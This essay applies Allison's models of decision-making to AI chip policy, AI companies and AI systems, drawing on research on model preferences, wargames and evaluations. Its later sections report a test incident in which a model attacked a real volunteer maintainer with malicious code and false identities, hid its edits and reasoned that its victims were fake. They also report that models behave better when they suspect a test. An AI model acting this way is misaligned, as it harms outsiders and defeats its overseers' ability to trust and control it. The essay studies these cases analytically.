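American policy on chip exports is hard to explain as the choice of a single actor. In April 2025 the Trump administration in effect stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, the administration said it would allow the sales. Some officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while members of Congress objected that they would help China catch up.

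Model I can explain the ban with one goal and the sales with another. It can even explain both with a single goal, because officials also linked the reversal to trade talks over rare earths, and the government could have imposed the ban to have something to trade away. But nobody had presented the ban that way in April. Model III better explains the timing, because the chip had hardly changed in three months, but the people who opposed the ban had got the president's attention.

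Foreign observers can also overestimate how much Washington agrees on China. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and security professionals and found that their views on China varied noticeably. Yet many perceived groupthink, which some called "hawkflation". An analyst in Beijing who relied on what these professionals say in public could easily mistake career caution for a national will.

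*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that formal models of signalling usually give a state a fixed type, such as aggressive or restrained, and examine how it can prove its type. In practice, the type changes when new people take office or current leaders change their minds. Even if a US president sincerely promised never to use superintelligence to threaten China's survival, China would still have to consider the next president.

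Patell and Guest also report that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. DeepMind was a private company based in London. The researchers overstated how unified the other side was, but an American analyst trying to predict China's reaction would still need to account for their belief.

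China is not a unitary actor either. Beijing's 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it left much of the work to companies and to local governments, which competed to attract AI firms and build data centres. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which he would not have needed to do if he had been directing a single national programme. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, though many Americans took it for the product of such a programme.

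More detail about the actors does not guarantee better forecasts. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict whom a policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. In some tests, one model considered all the parties together. In others, separate models each represented one party and could exchange messages. Using separate models did not beat the best method, which was to train a model further on the record of earlier policies, but it did add an account of how coalitions formed. This suggests that Model III may be more useful for explaining a policy than for predicting its effects, although the study did not test the unitary assumption, because the single model also saw the full list of parties.

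### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They find talk of a race mainly in the United States, where President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They fear that an American effort to beat China could provoke China into racing.

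AI Frontiers disagrees, saying that China "wants to win the race, just as the US does". The same article notes that the leading American laboratories openly aim at superintelligence or human-level general AI, while China's top laboratories speak of national leadership by 2030. A country can lead in selling and using AI without trying to build a superintelligence first. But Amadori and colleagues cite the head of China's Alibaba, who has called general AI the firm's primary objective. Chinese companies must also assist their government when asked, so a company's ambition could become the state's.

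Part of the disagreement is over whose intentions count as China's. Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build the most capable systems they can, but that doesn't show that the leadership has made this its overriding goal. What the leadership gives up for that goal is better evidence than its speeches. After Washington agreed to allow H20 sales in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. A government trying to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would have wanted every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about reducing its dependence on American suppliers. It could still be in a longer race, using Chinese chips. A decision to concentrate the country's computing power in one secret project would be strong evidence that it was trying to win a short race.

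A common remedy for such misreadings is to imagine the situation from the other side. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this remedy in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. In both countries they found the pattern of thinking behind a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence and the other sees a threat. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had assumed, and its effect depended on what people already believed. Someone who thinks the rival is hostile may become more alarmed after imagining its point of view. The participants were ordinary citizens rather than officials, but Abbe's (2026) review of the behavioural research also warns of risks in perspective-taking.

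In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. An analyst who treats a committee as one person may therefore overestimate how easily it can be reassured, even if its members all want the same thing.

### What companies want

Model I explains the commercial behaviour of AI companies well. Training a leading model costs so much that a company without customers or investors will soon be unable to train another. Whatever their founders' ideals, the leading companies sell access to their models, match each other's releases and compete for chips and researchers. Model I also explains why American chipmakers, as Le and colleagues recount, lobbied to adjust Washington's October 2022 limits on exports to China. A company that ignores its revenue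 loses ground to competitors, so an analyst can often predict a company's general direction without knowing who won its internal arguments.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows what analysts miss when they treat a company as a single rational actor. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many of the employees had a stake in a planned share sale, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

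OpenAI dismissed and then rehired its chief executive, but nobody had planned that sequence. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees and Microsoft could take away what made the company valuable. Model III explains how the dismissal happened and why it failed. An analyst who looked only at commercial incentives would not have predicted the dismissal but could have guessed that it would be reversed.

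In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter saying that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories, so the request for a way to slow the race came from people directing it as well as from their staff.

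This need not be inconsistent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all gain from a slower pace but cannot safely slow down alone. In either version of the game above, a rational company could race while its rivals raced and still sign a letter asking for a way to stop together, so the letter is weaker evidence of divided aims than the events of 2023. A company that slows down while its rivals continue is harder to explain, because in both versions a company does best by racing when its rival races.

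### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which the model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

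A Model I analyst can take Amodei at his word and conclude that the company values safety and judged better security to be worth the lost time. The six-week delay was considerable because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Another Model I analyst could assume that the company has a commercial goal. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's safety proposals, defence work and limits on military use as parts of a broad strategy to strengthen its market position. Customers and regulators may well reward a reputation for caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay was a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so the delay also supported a political campaign. But an explanation that fits both working for the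 military and refusing some of its requests would fit almost anything. It also risks centralized-direction bias, because different people may have made these decisions for different reasons.

An analyst using Model II would look at the preparations. A large training run needs chips, data, staff and security work, and different teams prepare them at different speeds. If the security work was late, the run may have slipped before anyone decided to delay it, and the company would have presented a missed date as a choice. In a Model III account, safety staff might have wanted a longer pause, while researchers and investors wanted none. Six weeks and 100 transferred employees could be the compromise between them. Amodei would then have been one participant in the bargaining, though the most powerful.

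The public record fits all of these accounts, and further statements by Amodei would not help much to choose between them. Engineering schedules from October would be more useful. If they show that the chips and data were ready, Model II becomes much less plausible. If they show that the run could not have started in November, the company gave up little by delaying, and the delay is little evidence of its values. Records of who proposed the delay, who objected and whether its length changed during the discussion would support or weaken Model III.

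To tell the two Model I accounts apart, an analyst would need to know what standard of security and alignment Anthropic had set and whether it would extend the delay if it missed that standard in January. A company concerned mainly with its reputation would have less reason to do so, especially if outsiders could not tell that it had fallen short.

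## Can AI systems be analysed as rational actors?

People apply the rational actor model to AI systems as well as to the companies that build them. They say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, or that a coding agent cheated because it wanted to pass the tests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system's behaviour the intentional stance. An observer assumes the system has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can detect, and the goals it ought to have, given what it is for, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals.

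Dennett's favourite example, like Allison's, was chess. Nobody can work out a chess computer's next move from its circuits, and few people could do so from its program, but a good player can often guess it by asking which move is best. Dennett defends this approach, the intentional stance, on the practical ground that it often predicts well when nothing else is feasible. The stance works badly when the machine malfunctions or has a design flaw, and the observer then has to ask how its makers built it.

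### What the theorem requires

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s seems to give the stance a firmer basis. It sets four conditions on the preferences of an agent that chooses among gambles.

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
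- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when each is only one possible result of a gamble and the gambles are otherwise identical.

If an agent meets all four, an observer can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility, or expected utility. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, B has a utility of 0.6. The agent therefore behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

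The theorem does not show that any particular system meets the conditions. The cabinet of three ministers described earlier fails transitivity, and many people fail independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice produces the second, so an agent that satisfied independence would not switch.

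A common reply is that inconsistent preferences cost an agent money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. A designer therefore has a reason to remove such cycles, but only if the system is likely to encounter those trades.

The theorem can also be made trivial, because any sequence of actions, even a random one, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. Thin rationality has the same weakness when applied to governments. To test the claim that an AI system maximizes utility, an analyst must specify the outcomes in advance and check whether the system's choices among them are consistent.

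### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran such a test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

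They then fitted the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)), where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better these curves reproduce a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

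Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. In larger models, the value of a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as the theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but an analyst who relied on the utilities to predict answers would still often be wrong.

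In one disturbing result, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this rate from a curve fitted to many comparisons, and they note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Analysts of governments often see officials deny preferences that their choices imply, and they usually assume the officials are hiding what they want. A language model might instead be responding differently to the two kinds of question.

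The forced choice also makes it easier to find that a model's preferences are complete, because the model cannot answer that it is indifferent or that the comparison makes no sense. Averaging over the order of the options hides some instability. For example, a model that always chose the option labelled "A" would appear indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute that such preferences are stable in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They tested survey methods for measuring which culture's values a model shares, and found that the results changed considerably with the format of the questions. They studied cultural values, so their results do not refute the trend towards fewer cycles in larger models. Both findings can be true if a model's average answers are orderly but its answer to any one question depends on the wording.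 To predict a single action, an analyst would then need to know how the choice is presented as well as the model's average preferences.

### Systematic and scattered failures

If an AI system is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from each other. Error is bias squared plus variance, and they define incoherence as the share that comes from variance.

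Suppose a model estimates a quantity ten times and the right answer is 100. In one case it answers 120 nine times and 100 once. The average is 118, so the squared bias is 324, the variance is 36, and only 10 per cent of the error is incoherent. Nine identical wrong answers suggest a stable cause. In another case it also answers 100 once, but the other nine answers are 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. The squared bias is then 25 and the variance 825, so 97 per cent of the error is incoherent, and there is little reason to look for a single cause.

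The tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same science question, runs with more reasoning than usual were less coherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

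Model size had a less uniform effect. Within one family of models, larger versions failed more coherently on easy questions and less coherently on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, they improved faster at identifying the correct target than at moving towards it consistently.

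Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they measured bias only on tasks with a known right answer, and they did not think training had rewarded the wrong thing in those tasks. They warn that bias could come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. They reduce scatter by averaging many attempts, which is rarely possible for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

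A stable cause is not always a goal, because nine identical wrong answers could come from one false fact in the training data. Varied actions can also serve a single goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night to get in. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to compare a system's actions or the outcomes they would bring about.

### The same crisis, different players

Even a consistent system may be hard to predict from its incentives alone. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention.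 The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude won all of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of its games with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. In the games between the two, Claude won all three without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one.

A rational player should change its strategy as a deadline approaches, because a reputation for restraint has less time to be useful. But if both sides were copies of the same perfect player, one would not be expected to win every open-ended game and the other every deadline game. If each game had been a coin toss, that split would have occurred in only one in 32 tournaments. There were only six games, and the two sides did not have identical forces, but the result suggests that an analyst needs to know which model is playing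 as well as what it stands to gain.

None of the three models ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. An analyst who expected them to compromise as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962 would have been wrong about all three.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found more agreement among older models in a simpler experiment. Chupilkin described five possible military interventions and varied seven facts about each, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. For each of the 640 resulting versions, he asked GPT-4o mini 100 times how strongly it favoured invading, on a scale from 0 to 100. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while each of the expected harms lowered it by much less.

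When he repeated the experiment on other models, mostly the same factors mattered, but the average score ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Model I is therefore better at predicting which way a change in costs or benefits will move these models than at predicting what any of them will do. It can also get the direction wrong, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less inclined to invade when victory was likely.

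### A real case: Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several of them a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of those 10 runs involved its Claude Mythos 5 model, which was used in 43 runs in total.

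In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, a volunteer with no connection to the test, into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A Model I analyst would ask what goal this best served. The obvious answer, which AISI also gives, is that the model was trying to complete the challenge. A wish to escape fits less well, since no agent tried to break out of the testing system. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the challenge appear impossible within the rules, which would give a single-minded problem-solver a reason to break them. But the model also broke the rules in some runs that had the necessary instructions, so the fault doesn't fully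 explain its behaviour.

The model had also described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then restarted the task, using a simulator to supply the results of the model's actions. They also questioned the model directly, starting from the same summaries.

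The added facts about the victim changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued attacking, or preparing to, in all 25 replays. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

This rules out the simplest account, in which a mistaken belief caused the attack and accurate information would have prevented it. A belief could still have played a part. When the investigators questioned the model after each turn of the replays, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing to support this. In Model I, actions follow from beliefs and goals, but here the action may have been shaping the belief.

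Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the challenge because a fair challenge would never depend on attacking a stranger. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

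A goal of finishing the task regardless of harm explains the persistence but not these arguments, because an agent indifferent to harm would not need them. An analyst could add that the model meant the arguments to deceive anyone monitoring it, but adding a goal for each fact that doesn't fit would let the analyst explain any behaviour.

A trained habit would explain both the persistence and the arguments. If training rewarded completed tasks, it may also have rewarded any reasoning that let the model continue, sound or not. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this hypothesis but admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked details of the training. Anthropic could test it by training versions of the model with different rewards and replaying the same summaries.

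A mistaken belief may matter more in other cases. Anthropic examined four separate incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Their instructions gave these models a much better reason to think their targets were not real.

### Good behaviour is ambiguous too

The same investigators ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they also checked its written reasoning for the main stated reason.

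| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
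| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted to deliver an attack, though GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one and Opus 5.5 never did. If their stated reasons are accurate, only GPT-5.5 would become more dangerous once the obstacles were gone. An analyst who inferred from the lack of delivery attempts that both models cared about the maintainer would not foresee this.

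The newer Anthropic models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent is a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

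### Two kinds of mirror imaging

Analysts can mirror-image an AI system by assuming it has human motives. A person who admits that an act would hurt someone and then does it is callous or a hypocrite. The same judgement may not apply to Mythos 5, because its answers and attacks came from separate runs that started from the same summary. The run that attacked had not necessarily reached the conclusion that the other run gave when questioned. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. People also say one thing and do another, but an interviewer cannot restart a person from the same moment to compare their words with their actions.

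Payne is less cautious. He quotes model output about how to exploit an opponent's impression of weakness and insists that reporting this is direct observation, not anthropomorphism. He did observe the models producing those words before they acted, but this doesn't show that the words determined the action, and the Mythos 5 replays are a reason to check whether they did.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the system is a perfect maximizer. This is an idealized form of mirror imaging, in which analysts give the system the reasoning they would like to be capable of. An analyst who assumed this about Mythos 5 would expect a single plan in all 43 runs and might explain the 34 without unsanctioned actions as strategic restraint. Differences between the runs, including chance, are a simpler explanation. But variation between runs does not prove that a system has no goal, because a rational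 player may need to be unpredictable, as in the inspection game between Moscow and Washington.

### Habits and teams

Trained habits resemble the routines in Model II, though this is only an analogy. A model may keep using a way of reasoning that training rewarded, even in a situation where it does damage, much as the Air Force's planners relied on a manual that classed the Cuban missiles as mobile. Analysts cannot read a model's habits as they can the Air Force's manual, so they have to infer them from experiments such as the replays.

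Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other beings and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings were only impressions, but they fit Allison's view that an actor can be very capable without having a single will.

Teams of agents can also be compared with Model III. If a company has one agent write software quickly and another reject anything unsafe, the program it releases may be a compromise that neither agent was instructed to produce. The agents in the AISI test all had the same assignment, so they are not an example of such bargaining. However, one of them posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and AISI found that later agents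 did use those accounts. An outsider who saw only the accounts and messages could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that someone was directing a campaign.
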